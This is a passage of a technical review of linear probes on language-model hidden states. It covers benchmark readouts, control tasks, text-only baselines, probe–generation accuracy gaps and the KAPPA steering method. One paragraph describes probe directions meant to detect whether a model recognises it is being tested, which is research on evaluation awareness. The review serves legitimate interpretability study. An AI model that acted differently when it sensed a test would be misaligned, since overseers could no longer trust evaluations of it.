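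| Benchmarks averaged | Angle to the common direction |
|---|---|
| 1 | 72° |
| 3 | 60° |
| 10 | 43° |
| 50 | 23° |

With three benchmarks, the average would still be 60 degrees from the common direction. With 50, a researcher could estimate it quite well.

Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *RepBench*, tested this kind of pooling on a large scale, though for a different property. They grouped 44,387 texts from 337 public datasets into 94 targets based on what each dataset is supposed to measure, such as formal mathematical reasoning or resistance to social bias, with at least two independent benchmarks per target. They averaged the hidden states for each benchmark and then averaged across benchmarks, so that a large dataset could not dominate.

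For 16 targets with at least six benchmarks each, the researchers split the benchmarks into two groups and tried to match each target's average vector in one group with the same target's average vector in the other. With one benchmark in each group, the correct match ranked first 20.6% of the time, compared with 6.25% by chance. With three in each group, this rose to 33.9%, and all 12 models improved at every step. Much of a single benchmark's vector is therefore specific to that benchmark, and averaging over several brings out what they share.

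Li and colleagues also trained classifiers for each target on all but one of its benchmarks and tested them on the remaining one. The best method on average, which takes the difference between the mean hidden states of positive and negative examples, reached a mean AUC of 0.814 over the 94 targets and 12 models. Vocabulary probably explains a large part of this transfer. In a separate matching test over all 94 targets, hidden states reached an AUC of 0.755, while simple counts of words and word pairs reached 0.736.

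*RepBench* shows that directions for the subject of a text can carry over between benchmarks. It is still unclear whether pooling would reveal a common direction for correctness, because the vectors in these matching tests represent what a question is about, not whether an answer is right. A straightforward test would be to train correctness probes on many benchmarks, average their directions and evaluate the result on a benchmark not used to train any of the probes.

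### What correlated scores imply

Readers of score tables believe that benchmarks measure common abilities mainly because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Factor analysis summarises this pattern. It calculates the correlations between benchmark scores across models, then estimates a small number of underlying variables that could account for them.

With three benchmarks and a correlation of 0.9 between each pair, for example, the main component of the correlation matrix has a size of 1 + 2 × 0.9 = 2.8 out of a total of 3. It accounts for 93% of the variance, and a researcher might call it general ability. (This calculation is principal component analysis. Factor analysis proper also separates out the variance unique to each benchmark, but would find the same single factor here.)

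The result depends strongly on which models are in the table. Suppose that each score is the sum of a general part, which depends on the model's size and training, and a benchmark-specific part with a variance of 1. If the models range from very small to very large, the general part might have a variance of 9, which gives a correlation of 9/10 = 0.9 between benchmarks. Among models of similar size, its variance might be only 1. The correlation then falls to 0.5, and with three benchmarks the main component accounts for 67% of the variance instead of 93%, although nothing inside any model has changed.

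The analysis also doesn't use hidden states. Two toy cases show that the correlation between scores has little to do with the angle between readouts. In both, every question has a yes-or-no answer, and a model's hidden state contains a signal that is positive for yes and negative for no, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The model answers yes if the sum is positive. Signal strengths of 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 give accuracies of 69.1%, 84.1%, 93.3% and 97.7%.

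In the first case, all models represent medical answers along axis 1 and legal answers along axis 2, and better training strengthens both signals equally. In the second case, all models represent both along axis 1, but whether a model's training data included good medical texts is independent of whether it included good legal texts.

| | Orthogonal readouts: medicine | Orthogonal readouts: law | Common readout: medicine | Common readout: law |
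|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 69.1% | 69.1% | 69.1% | 69.1% |
| Model 2 | 84.1% | 84.1% | 69.1% | 93.3% |
| Model 3 | 93.3% | 93.3% | 93.3% | 69.1% |
| Model 4 | 97.7% | 97.7% | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| Correlation across models | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Angle between readouts | 90° | 90° | 0° | 0° |

With orthogonal readouts, factor analysis would find a single factor that explains everything. With a common readout, it would find two unrelated abilities.

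Factor analysis describes how scores vary between models, while a readout describes how hidden states vary between questions within one model. Near-orthogonal readouts therefore don't refute a general factor, and a general factor makes a common readout likely only if there is some reason for the models to differ in the readout itself. There could be such a reason in the second case. If the models had equal knowledge but different amounts of noise along axis 1, the common readout would make their medical and legal scores rise and fall together.

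A general factor is still useful for predicting a model's score on one benchmark from its scores on others, although it doesn't show where in the model the answers come from. A readout shows where a linear probe can find the answers to one benchmark, but we can't use it to predict whether the next model to improve in medicine will also improve in law.

### Changing the training tasks

Linking a model's hidden states to its performance requires an experiment that changes what the model learns and then measures both. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, the study of city coordinates, does this. Its transformers receive an identification number for each city but not the coordinates. They train on up to seven tasks, such as calculating the distance between two cities or the angle formed by three, or determining whether two line segments between cities cross.

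Models trained only on distance questions arranged the cities in thread-like shapes, while models trained only on angle questions arranged them in a flat sheet. A linear probe could still recover the cities' coordinates from most of these models. So probes can succeed on models whose representations differ greatly in geometry, because a probe picks up only the directions that help predict its labels.

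Among models trained on two or three tasks each, even pairs with no tasks in common reached a CKA of about 0.85 in the deeper layers. High performance alone does not explain this similarity, since nearly all the single-task models were also accurate. The exception was the crossing task, which models could not learn on its own but did learn alongside any other task. In a model trained on all seven tasks, the principal components of the hidden states formed a recognisable map of the world.

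In this setting, the tasks do constrain the model's geometry, as Kim and Lee's wording suggests, an effect that experiments on frozen models cannot show. All seven tasks depend on the same coordinates, so training on several of them favours one common map rather than separate representations. Benchmarks would converge in a similar way only if they depended on common underlying information, which is plausible for two medical exams and less obvious for medicine and law.

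Tasks that shared a map did not always improve together. The study took the model trained on all seven tasks and fine-tuned it on 100 invented cities in the Atlantic, using questions from only one task. After fine-tuning on angles, the model could also use the new cities in the other tasks, but after fine-tuning on distances, it could use them only for distances. Similarity between the geometries of single-task models partly predicted these results. The model trained only on distances had the most unusual geometry, and distance training also transferred least to other tasks.

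Fine-tuning on two tasks at once did not solve the problem. Combinations that included the distance task tended to do worse than fine-tuning on the better of the two tasks alone. After fine-tuning that included distance, probes trained on other cities misplaced the new cities by nearly ten times as much as after fine-tuning without it. A model that had seen the new cities from the start of training placed them as accurately as any others, so their invented locations did not cause these errors.

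The study describes these links as correlational, and it used small transformers of a single design. The corresponding experiment for language models would be to fine-tune one model on new medical facts, test it on benchmarks in medicine and other fields, and check whether the overlap between the benchmarks' readouts before fine-tuning predicted which scores would rise.

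## Whether the probe reads format, topic or wording instead

We can learn about abilities from comparing readouts only if the probes pick up information related to those abilities. Information is decodable when a probe can predict a label from hidden states outside its training data. It is specific to an ability when the probe relies on something the model works out by using that ability, and could not predict the label equally well from the format, topic or wording of the questions. For example, a probe might separate medical from legal questions because the medical ones mention patients. The label is then decodable, but we learn nothing about how the model answers medical questions.

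The risk that a probe reads format, topic or wording depends on what it predicts. A task probe predicts which benchmark, subject or type of reasoning a question belongs to. All questions from one subject have the same label, so anything typical of the subject can reveal the label. For an answer-key probe, the label changes from one question to the next. Most recent studies of format and topic used task probes, so their results only partly apply to Kim and Lee's readouts.

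### Control tasks and text-only baselines

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much of a probe's accuracy could come from memorisation. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model. In the control task, each distinct word gets a random tag that stays the same wherever the word appears. If "dog" gets the tag "verb", every "dog" in the data counts as a verb. A probe can learn these tags only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task:

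| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The two probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the neural network is much better at memorising, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks best. The linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

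The same idea works for benchmark subjects. Here a task probe has to separate knowledge subjects from reasoning subjects, and the control labels divide the same subjects arbitrarily:

| Subject | Real label | Control label |
|---|---|---|
| Anatomy | knowledge | group 1 |
| Genetics | knowledge | group 2 |
| Algebra | reasoning | group 1 |
| Logic | reasoning | group 2 |

Suppose the probe is 95% accurate on the real labels and 90% accurate on the control labels, with questions from all four subjects in both the training set and the test set. Its selectivity is only 5 points, so it may just have memorised a label for each subject. A text-only baseline, which is a classifier that receives the words of the question but no hidden states, tests whether the wording alone predicts the labels. If the baseline reaches 93% on the real labels, perhaps from words such as "artery" and "equation", the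 hidden states add only 2 points.

The random labels have to be assigned to something that recurs across the training and test questions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes a control task only as giving random labels to inputs. But if each benchmark question appears only once, a probe cannot learn the random labels of the test questions, so its control accuracy would stay near 25% with four options. Selectivity would then equal accuracy above guessing and add no information.

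*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether inserting a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will recover the answer. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could gain accuracy by detecting a state's position. Position is therefore a good choice of recurring unit for the control task, which gives all states at the same position the same random label. A second control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 of the main probes did better than this second control, by an average of 0.284 AUC in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, so they detect more than position.

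Control tasks have their own weaknesses. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that Hewitt and Liang's version can be trivial, since the best solution is to memorise a tag for each known word and guess the most common tag for the rest. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that seemed highly selective by other measures still reached 74.48% on random word tags. If the hidden states clearly encode which word is present, even a modest probe can do well on the control task, so low selectivity does not always mean that the probe is too powerful.

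### Knowledge and reasoning subjects in five models

In *Do Knowledge and Reasoning Oriented Benchmarks Induce Stable Representation Signatures in LLMs?*, Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad asked whether a model's internal state differs recognisably between knowledge and reasoning questions. They combined random relabelling with a text-only baseline, and tested OLMo 3 7B, Apertus 1.5 8B, Qwen 3.5 9B and 27B, and Gemma 4 31B. They classed eight MMLU subjects as knowledge, including anatomy, prehistory and professional law, and eight others as reasoning, including abstract algebra, formal logic and college physics.

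For each model, they followed these steps:

1. Run 100 questions from each subject through the model. At the last prompt token of every layer, save the residual stream and what each of the layer's two parts adds to it.
2. Find the layer and type of vector for which the averages of the two groups lie furthest apart, relative to the variation within the groups.
3. Train a linear probe there on most of the subjects and test it on the others, rotating until every subject has been in the test set.
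4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for all 12,870 ways of labelling eight of the 16 subjects "knowledge", and count how often the score is at least as high as with the real labels.

The fourth step gives an exact *p*-value. It also accounts for step 2's use of all the subjects to choose the layer, because every relabelling has the same advantage.

The probes reached a macro-F1 of 0.78 to 0.81, and at most 0.42% of the relabellings scored as high. Macro-F1 averages a measure of accuracy over the two groups, and guessing scores about 0.5. Judged by these scores alone, all five models would seem to have an internal signature of knowledge or reasoning.

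The next test used only the text of the prompts. It described each prompt by its short strings of characters, reduced both the text features and the hidden states to 64 numbers, and trained the same kind of classifier on each. The text classifier scored 0.755:

| Model | Original probe, macro-F1 | Advantage over text in the matched test | *p*-value of the advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.781 | 0.048 | 0.29 |
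| Apertus 1.5 8B | 0.804 | 0.070 | 0.18 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.805 | 0.047 | 0.29 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 0.796 | 0.017 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.805 | 0.051 | 0.30 |

None of these advantages is significant. Even prompt length helps distinguish knowledge questions from reasoning questions, since they averaged 179 and 135 tokens respectively in OLMo.

Two classifiers can score similarly for different reasons, so a good text baseline does not prove that the probe relies on the same text features. Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad therefore also removed whatever part of the hidden states a linear model could predict from the text. Macro-F1 fell by 11 to 19 points, and none of the five results remained significant at the 0.01 level they had set in advance. The adjusted states still identified the individual subject far better than chance, so the adjustment had not erased everything. It may still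 have removed some real signal, because a question that needs algebra usually contains algebra vocabulary.

The layer that best separated the groups also varied. No model had the same best layer and vector type in all three sets of tasks tested, and measuring separation with a different formula gave a different best place in every model. A researcher who wanted to monitor or alter a "reasoning layer" would not know which layer to use.

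### Why the test needs unseen subjects

If anatomy questions appear in both the training and test sets, a probe can learn to recognise anatomy and associate it with its label, without detecting anything that anatomy has in common with genetics or law. If every subject appears in both sets, a probe that recognised all 16 subjects perfectly would score 100% on any division of them into labelled groups, including a meaningless one.

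The study showed this in OLMo by dividing the subjects alphabetically. When the training and test sets both contained questions from every subject, the probe's macro-F1 on this arbitrary division was 0.802, slightly higher than the 0.781 for the division between knowledge and reasoning on unseen subjects. When whole subjects were kept out of training, the score for the alphabetical division fell to 0.574.

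The significance test has to shuffle whole subjects for the same reason. Shuffling labels among the 1,600 questions treats them as 1,600 independent pieces of evidence about knowledge and reasoning, although there are only 16 subjects. In the alphabetical test, shuffling questions gave *p* = 0.0001 for a meaningless division, while shuffling subjects gave *p* = 0.228.

This strictness makes real effects harder to detect. In 5% of the relabellings, the hidden states beat the text classifier by more than 0.108 to 0.129, depending on the model. The hidden states would therefore have needed a macro-F1 of about 0.86 or more to beat the text classifier at even the 5% level. An advantage of 0.05 might be real, but 16 subjects are too few to distinguish it from chance.

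Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad measured this limitation by adding artificial signals to OLMo's hidden states. At a fixed layer, the text-adjusted probe detected none of ten signals that separated the groups by two standard deviations, and only five of ten at four standard deviations. The full procedure, which also selects the layer, missed all ten even at four standard deviations. They caution that moderate effects remain possible. The study gives good reason to doubt claims of a knowledge or reasoning signature based on probe accuracy alone, but it does not rule out such a signature.

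### Three benchmarks in Qwen3-14B

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) draw a stronger conclusion in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*. They tested Qwen3-14B on 250 questions from each of three benchmarks: LogiQA 2.0 for deductive reasoning, ARC-Challenge for inductive reasoning and αNLI for abductive reasoning (choosing the best explanation). LogiQA and ARC questions have four options, while αNLI questions have two. At layer 32 of 40, a linear probe identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy.

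They then fitted a regression that predicted the hidden states from the source benchmark, the number of options and the response length, and subtracted its predictions from the hidden states. The probe's accuracy on what remained was about 33.5%, compared with 33.3% for guessing. They conclude that format accounts for all of the separation.

The problem is that each type of reasoning came from a single benchmark, so "LogiQA" and "deductive" are two names for the same 250 questions. Removing the source therefore removes the label too. Suppose a hidden state is a single number and there are two questions of each type:

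| | Deductive (LogiQA) | Inductive (ARC) | Abductive (αNLI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original values | 4, 6 | 9, 11 | 14, 16 |
| After subtracting each source's average | −1, 1 | −1, 1 | −1, 1 |

The original values separate the three types perfectly, and the adjusted values are identical. This would happen whether the original differences came from format or from three different ways of reasoning. The same is true of hidden states with thousands of numbers. When all groups have the same average, the best-fitting logistic regression gives every number a weight of zero, so the probe can only guess. The regression that Sahoo and colleagues used for the adjustment shrinks its predictions slightly, which makes the averages nearly equal instead of exactly equal, but it was still almost certain before they ran the experiment that the probe would fall to chance.

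Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that removing the source may also remove genuine signal. They propose removing only the number of options and the response length, but leave this milder test to future work. Their other results suggest that removing only these features would have a smaller effect. When they used only the four-option questions from LogiQA and ARC, the probe still separated the two benchmarks almost perfectly, so the number of options cannot explain this. A classifier that received only the number of options scored 33.3%, which is no better than guessing, though they take it as a sign that this feature partly separates the types. A classifier that used the feature well would score about 67%, by identifying every αNLI question and half of the others.

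They also looked for differences in how the model reasons. Its written reasoning matched the description of the expected type, out of three, in 42.5% of cases, where guessing would give 33.3%. Pushing the hidden states from one type towards another during generation corrected 40.0% of the wrong answers tested, compared with 31.7% for random directions (*p* = 0.286), but this test used at most 15 questions. Both results are compatible with the model reasoning in much the same way on all three benchmarks, but neither is precise enough to establish this.

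If each type of reasoning comes from only one benchmark, a probe could reach 100% accuracy by detecting LogiQA questions rather than deduction. No statistical adjustment can fix this afterwards, because the data contain no deductive questions from other benchmarks. The researcher needs either several benchmarks for each type, with whole benchmarks held out for testing, or one benchmark that contains questions of different types.

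### Queries with misleading wording

Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, designed their data to avoid this problem. Their probes predict what a user's request requires, before the model generates a response. Each request has three yes-or-no labels:

- whether it needs information from an external source;
- whether it needs processing, such as a calculation or comparison;
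- whether it changes something in the world, such as making a booking.

The three labels combine into eight classes. Half of the training requests come from groups of eight about the same scenario, one for each class, so the topic of a scenario does not reveal the class. Each group stays entirely in either the training set or the test set.

They also wrote 220 requests with misleading wording. One states that a report called "Current Stock" lists 44 cables, then asks how many cables it lists. The title suggests that the model has to look up live data, but the request already contains the answer. They compared the probes with three text-only baselines, which used word counts, word and character sequences, and sentence embeddings from a separate neural network. The table shows how often all three labels were right:

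| Test | Probes on four models | Text-only baselines | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test, 920 requests | 92.5–94.8% | 83.3–86.0% | 12.5% |
| Misleading wording, 220 requests | 58.2–62.3% | 35.9–38.6% | 12.5% |

The probes beat the best baseline by about 7–9 points on the main test and by about 20–24 points on the misleading requests. This is good evidence that the hidden states contain information beyond the cues the baselines use. However, the probes' scores also fell by more than 30 points on the misleading requests, so they must depend partly on the same sort of wording as the baselines.

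The evidence is stronger for some of the three labels than for others. In Llama 3.1 8B, the probe for external information was right on 73% of the misleading requests targeting this label, against 65% for the best baseline, a difference of six requests out of 77. The probe for changes in the world had the widest lead, with 97% against 79%. But Choo and colleagues define this label by the explicit verbs in the request, so "find a hotel" counts as changing nothing even if the user wants to book one. A probe that recognised the right verbs would do well on this label. Choo and colleagues also note that language models wrote and screened the misleading requests, and that stylistic shortcuts may remain.

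This result is compatible with the one on knowledge and reasoning. In *Structured but Silent*, the label varies between requests on the same topic, so hundreds of requests provide separate evidence. The MMLU study has only 16 separate units because every question in a subject has the same label, and a text classifier can use each subject's vocabulary to predict that label.

### Controls for answer-key probes

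Answer-key probes resemble the second design, because the correct option varies within every subject. Recognising a question as anatomy does not help to choose between A and D if each letter is correct equally often in anatomy. This changes how the controls work:

| Control | Task probe | Answer-key probe |
|---|---|---|
| Text-only baseline | tests for typical vocabulary and format | tests for clues in the question and options |
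| Keeping whole subjects for testing | essential | needed to show that the readout extends to new subjects |
| Relabelling whole subjects | gives the correct *p*-value | does not apply; shuffle answers within each subject instead |
| Random label for each subject | shows whether the probe memorises subjects | shows the same, but memorising helps only if some letters are correct more often |
| Removing source identity | removes the label if each source has only one label | safe if the answers are balanced within each source |
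| Changing the wording | tests whether the label survives | tests whether the same readout still works |

The text-only baseline is the most important of these for accuracy, because the correct option may be longer or more carefully worded than the others, and a baseline built from the visible answer can detect such clues. It does not address the shared-label argument about different models, which applies even when the text contains no clues.

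Wording can also affect how well answer-key probes work. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) paired benchmark questions with correct or incorrect answers and trained probes to tell them apart. They then added typos, changed the word order or translated the text into French and Spanish, and retrained the probes on each altered version. In Llama 3.1 8B, the probes' AUC fell on all four datasets as the text became less like ordinary English, most steeply on MMLU. It also fell on the MMLU questions that the model answered correctly in their original form.

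Because Haller and colleagues retrained the probes each time, the decline shows that right and wrong answers became harder to separate in the hidden states. It does not show that the original probes relied on wording. Some changes may make the text harder to understand. On a set of simple true and false statements, the model's judgements when it was asked directly declined even more steeply than the probes did. To test whether a probe relies on wording, a researcher could train it on the original questions and apply it unchanged to reworded ones that the model still answers correctly.

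Changing the wording of the prompts can also rotate a probe direction. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, studied directions meant to show whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Each direction is the difference between the average hidden states for prompts that announce a test and prompts that suggest ordinary use. He tried 36 combinations of wording around identical task texts. Two directions built with the same wording but different tasks had a cosine of 0.9995, while directions built with different wording had an average cosine of 0.37, or an angle of about 68 degrees.

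Noël's directions are particularly sensitive to wording because it is the only difference between the two sets of prompts. An answer-key probe uses the same instructions for right and wrong answers, so their wording probably has a smaller effect. Wording and answer format could still contribute to the near-right angles that Kim and Lee found between benchmarks. Differences in answer format made Opiełka and colleagues' function vectors nearly orthogonal.

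To test this directly, one could put the same MMLU questions in two formats, train an answer-key probe on each and measure the angle between the readouts. If that angle were almost as large as the one between MMLU and MedQA, format alone could explain the separation between the benchmarks. If it were much smaller, differences in content would be the more likely explanation.

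## What it means when probe accuracy exceeds generation accuracy

Kim and Lee found that probe accuracy consistently matched or exceeded generation accuracy, and concluded that benchmark scores also reflect "decoding efficiency". On this reading, a model may represent the right answer in its hidden states and still fail to output it, so two models with equally good hidden states could get different scores.

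If a probe gets 80 of 100 questions right and the model gets 60, the probe–generation gap is 20 points. Expressing this as a decoding efficiency of 60/80, or 75%, would treat the probe's accuracy as the amount of knowledge stored in the model. But the probe, unlike the model, has trained on hundreds or thousands of labelled answers from the same benchmark. A probe can also do worse than the model, which would put the efficiency above 100%.

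### The size of the gap

Park and colleagues measured the gap on eleven sets of questions. Their prediction probes used the model's hidden states to predict which option it would choose, often with more than 90% accuracy. In the table, "agreement" is the share of questions on which the answer-key probe and the model pick the same option.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5 7B accuracy | Gap | Agreement | Llama 3.1 8B accuracy | Gap | Agreement |
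|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8k (mathematics) | 47.8 | +2.5 | 60.3 | 32.6 | +4.1 | 53.7 |
| BBH-Algorithmic (logic) | 51.0 | +4.4 | 69.6 | 45.1 | +5.5 | 62.1 |
| BBH-NLP (language) | 61.1 | +5.1 | 69.8 | 59.6 | +3.9 | 73.9 |
| MMLU Humanities | 59.9 | +2.6 | 78.5 | 58.6 | +3.4 | 77.9 |
| MMLU Social Sciences | 78.8 | +0.2 | 95.9 | 74.0 | −0.6 | 90.5 |
| MMLU STEM | 65.2 | +0.2 | 89.7 | 54.7 | +0.2 | 91.1 |
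| ARC-Challenge | 90.9 | 0.0 | 98.5 | 85.0 | +0.2 | 98.0 |
| PubMedQA (medical research) | 72.3 | −0.3 | 89.8 | 75.7 | 0.0 | 96.4 |
| TruthfulQA | 58.8 | +21.3 | 61.8 | 56.7 | +19.6 | 62.1 |
| BBQ-Age (social bias) | 83.2 | +9.3 | 84.0 | 59.9 | +29.3 | 59.2 |
| BBQ-Religion (social bias) | 79.6 | +0.7 | 98.5 | 67.6 | +10.6 | 79.1 |

The gap between probe and generation accuracy is close to zero on most knowledge benchmarks. Kim and Lee's three benchmarks consist largely of exam questions, and the MMLU gaps here run from −0.6 to +3.4 points. If their models behave similarly, probe accuracy that "matches or exceeds" generation accuracy may mostly just match it.

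On MMLU STEM, where the gap between probe and generation accuracy is near zero, Llama answers 54.7% of the questions correctly and agrees with the probe on 91.1%, so the two must choose the same wrong option on at least 36.4%. The probe was trained on the correct answers but still reproduced most of the model's mistakes. The hidden states at that layer therefore probably held little linear information about the right answer beyond what the model was already using.

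On GSM8k, by contrast, Qwen's gap is only 2.5 points, but the probe and the model disagree on 39.7% of the questions. The gap is a net figure, so it can be small even when there are large differences in both directions. Here, the probe could be right and the model wrong on as many as 21.1% of the questions, with the reverse on as many as 18.6%.

On TruthfulQA, the gap between probe accuracy and generation accuracy shrinks as Qwen3 models get larger, from 22.2 points at 4B to 14.2 at 14B and 9.6 at 32B. Generation accuracy rises faster than probe accuracy. Park and colleagues suggest that small models distilled from larger ones may inherit knowledge they can't use reliably. Distillation cannot be the whole explanation, because Mistral 7B v0.3 was not distilled and has a gap of 28.8 points.

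### The angle between the two probes

Park and colleagues also compared the readout subspaces of the answer-key probe and the prediction probe on the three benchmarks where the probe and the model disagreed most. The average angle between the subspaces was 60 to 80 degrees in the middle layers. In the later layers it approached 90 degrees, about the same as for random subspaces. They conclude that the model represents the correct answer and its own choice along distinct directions.

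The probes' outputs were more alike than these angles suggest. When Park and colleagues projected the hidden states onto the two subspaces, the CKA between the projections was 0.4 to 0.8, compared with at most about 0.2 for random subspaces. The two probes' scores for the same option correlated at about 0.61 to 0.68 on the benchmarks with large gaps and at 0.97 to 0.99 on those with small gaps. Part of the separation in the weights may be noise, as in comparisons between benchmarks. Retraining the answer-key probe on separate halves of the questions would show whether it is.

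Across eight benchmarks, larger angles went with more disagreement between probe and model. The rank correlation was 0.976 for Llama (*p* = 0.001) and 0.619 for Qwen (*p* = 0.106). Some correlation is expected because both quantities compare the answer-key probe with the model's choice, the angle through weights and the disagreement through predictions. The correlation does not show that the angle causes the errors.

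### KAPPA: writing the probe's answer into the model

KAPPA, the intervention that Park and colleagues propose, changes the hidden state so that the model tends to choose the option the answer-key probe prefers. Let **k** be the answer-key probe's scores for the options, **p** the prediction probe's scores, and *W* the prediction probe's weights, with one column per option. The new hidden state is

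*h*′ = *h* + *W*(*W*ᵀ*W*)⁻¹(α**k** − **p**)

This is the smallest change that makes the prediction probe's scores equal to α**k**. Suppose that for three options **k** is (1, 3, 0) and **p** is (4, 2, 0), so the model is about to choose A while the answer-key probe scores B highest. With α = 1, the prediction scores become (1, 3, 0). Park and colleagues used α = 30 when they changed a single layer and α = 10 when they changed three or six layers. In this example, α = 30 would give (30, 90, 0). They applied the change at the last prompt token and at every token the model then generated.

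| Model and benchmark | Unchanged | KAPPA, one layer | KAPPA, six layers | Answer-key probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8k | 32.6 | 34.9 | 36.6 | 36.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, BBH-Algorithmic | 45.1 | 49.3 | 50.1 | 50.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, BBH-NLP | 59.6 | 62.4 | 60.2 | 63.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TruthfulQA | 56.7 | 67.8 | 73.5 | 76.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, BBQ-Age | 59.9 | 73.8 | 76.8 | 89.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, BBQ-Religion | 67.6 | 75.7 | 68.8 | 78.1 |
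| Qwen3 14B, GSM8k | 63.5 | 53.0 | 60.8 | 56.6 |

KAPPA generally moves the model's accuracy towards the probe's. In the last row, the probe is less accurate than the model, and KAPPA lowers the model's accuracy. Gains were smaller for Qwen2.5 7B, whose TruthfulQA accuracy rose from 58.8 to 64.1 with six layers, while the probe's was 80.1.

These results show that the prediction directions influence the answer. They are weaker evidence that the hidden states already encoded the right answers, because KAPPA inserts the probe's answer, including anything the probe learned from its labels. The same formula could be used to insert the answer of a classifier given only the question text. If accuracy rose as much, the gain would not be evidence of knowledge in the hidden states.

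Park and colleagues also tested a simpler method that adds the same vector to the hidden state for every question. The vector is the average difference between hidden states after a correct and an incorrect option. It raised Mistral's TruthfulQA accuracy from 40.7 to 52.8, closing 12.1 points of its 28.8-point gap. Because the vector is the same for every question, it can't contain the answer to any particular one. It must have changed how the model used information it already had, or made some kinds of answer more likely.

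With KAPPA, probes trained on one benchmark usually did little for another. Exceptions included probes from BBH-NLP, which raised agreement on GSM8k by 4.81 points, and probes from TruthfulQA, which raised it on BBQ-Age by 5.72 points even though TruthfulQA has four numbered options and BBQ-Age has three lettered ones. When probes from GSM8k or BBH-Algorithmic were used on BBH-NLP, the gains came mostly from questions that need logic, such as working out dates, while questions such as recommending films showed more losses than gains. This fits Kim and Lee's claim that benchmarks with similar demands partly share a readout. The transfer from TruthfulQA to BBQ-Age could also have a simpler cause, if both benchmarks reward cautious answers.

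Without answer options, KAPPA had little effect. Qwen2.5 7B went from 41.7% to 44.2% on TruthfulQA, from 89.7% to 89.9% on BBQ-Age and from 91.6% to 90.7% on GSM8k.

### Five explanations for a positive gap

A probe may beat a model for several reasons, and more than one can apply to the same benchmark.

| Explanation | Test that isolates it |
|---|---|
| The model represents the answer but doesn't use it | Correct the model's own output scores using the same labels, and see whether the probe is still better |
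| The probe learned regularities of the benchmark from its labels | Train a classifier on the text alone, or on another model's hidden states |
| The model has a constant bias towards or against some options | Fit one constant for each kind of option on the training questions |
| The scoring method misreads the model | Check how much probability falls on the permitted answers, and score the written answers too |
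| The researcher picked the best of many layers | Choose the layer using training data only |

Layer choice is the easiest problem to deal with. Suppose probes at 32 layers each have a true accuracy of 60%, and the researcher reports the best score on 200 test questions. If the layers' errors were independent, that score would average about 67%. Neighbouring layers make similar errors, so the real inflation is smaller. Park and colleagues chose layers on separate validation questions, so layer choice can hardly explain a gap of 20 points.

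### Base rates in BBQ

Each BBQ question is about people in a short text, and one of its three answer options is "undetermined". This option is correct for about half of the questions. Llama 3.1 8B chose it on only 13% to 27% of questions, depending on the subset, whereas the answer-key probes predicted it on 38% to 51%. Even at 27%, the model would name a person when the correct answer was "undetermined" on at least 23% of all questions. Park and colleagues suggest that models favor definite answers.

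A probe can be more accurate than the model's own answers without using any extra information from the text. Suppose a question's options are two people and "undetermined", and the model calculates a score for how strongly the text supports "undetermined". The score averages +1 when that option is correct and −1 when a person is correct, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. The model answers "undetermined" only if the score is above 1.5. Otherwise it names a person, and if a person is correct, it always names the right one. The probe uses the same score but has learned from its labels that the best threshold is 0.

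| | Threshold | Chooses "undetermined" | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 1.5 | 16% | 65% |
| Probe | 0 | 50% | 84% |

The gap is 19 points, although the model and the probe have the same information. The figures fall within the ranges Park and colleagues report for Llama.

The size of the gap depends on the mix of questions. If "undetermined" were the right answer to only 5% of them, the best threshold would be about 1.47, and the model's own threshold would be almost optimal. A probe trained on that mix would have almost no advantage. The probe trained on BBQ is therefore partly learning how often the benchmark's designers made "undetermined" the right answer.

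A probe can locate the "undetermined" option wherever it appears and raise that option's score. Reordering the options does not prevent this, and neither does choosing the prompt format with the most even spread of predictions, as Park and colleagues did from 32 candidates. To test for this, a researcher could fit one constant on the training questions, add it to the model's own score for "undetermined", and see how much of the gap between probe and generation accuracy remains.

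### A correct ranking behind a misplaced threshold

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, ran this kind of test on logic questions. Each question lists premises and asks whether a conclusion follows, YES or NO. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and the others differed from a valid one by a single edit. The questions used 30 logical structures, and the probe was always tested on a structure it had not seen in training.

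Qwen3-0.6B answered YES every time, which gives an accuracy of 50%. A probe on its hidden states was right 89.8% of the time, with an AUC of 0.964. The margin, which is the model's output score for YES minus its score for NO, had an AUC of 0.887. It tended to be higher for valid conclusions, but it was positive for every conclusion, so the model never answered NO. The average margin was 4.6 standard deviations above zero, the point where the answer would change.

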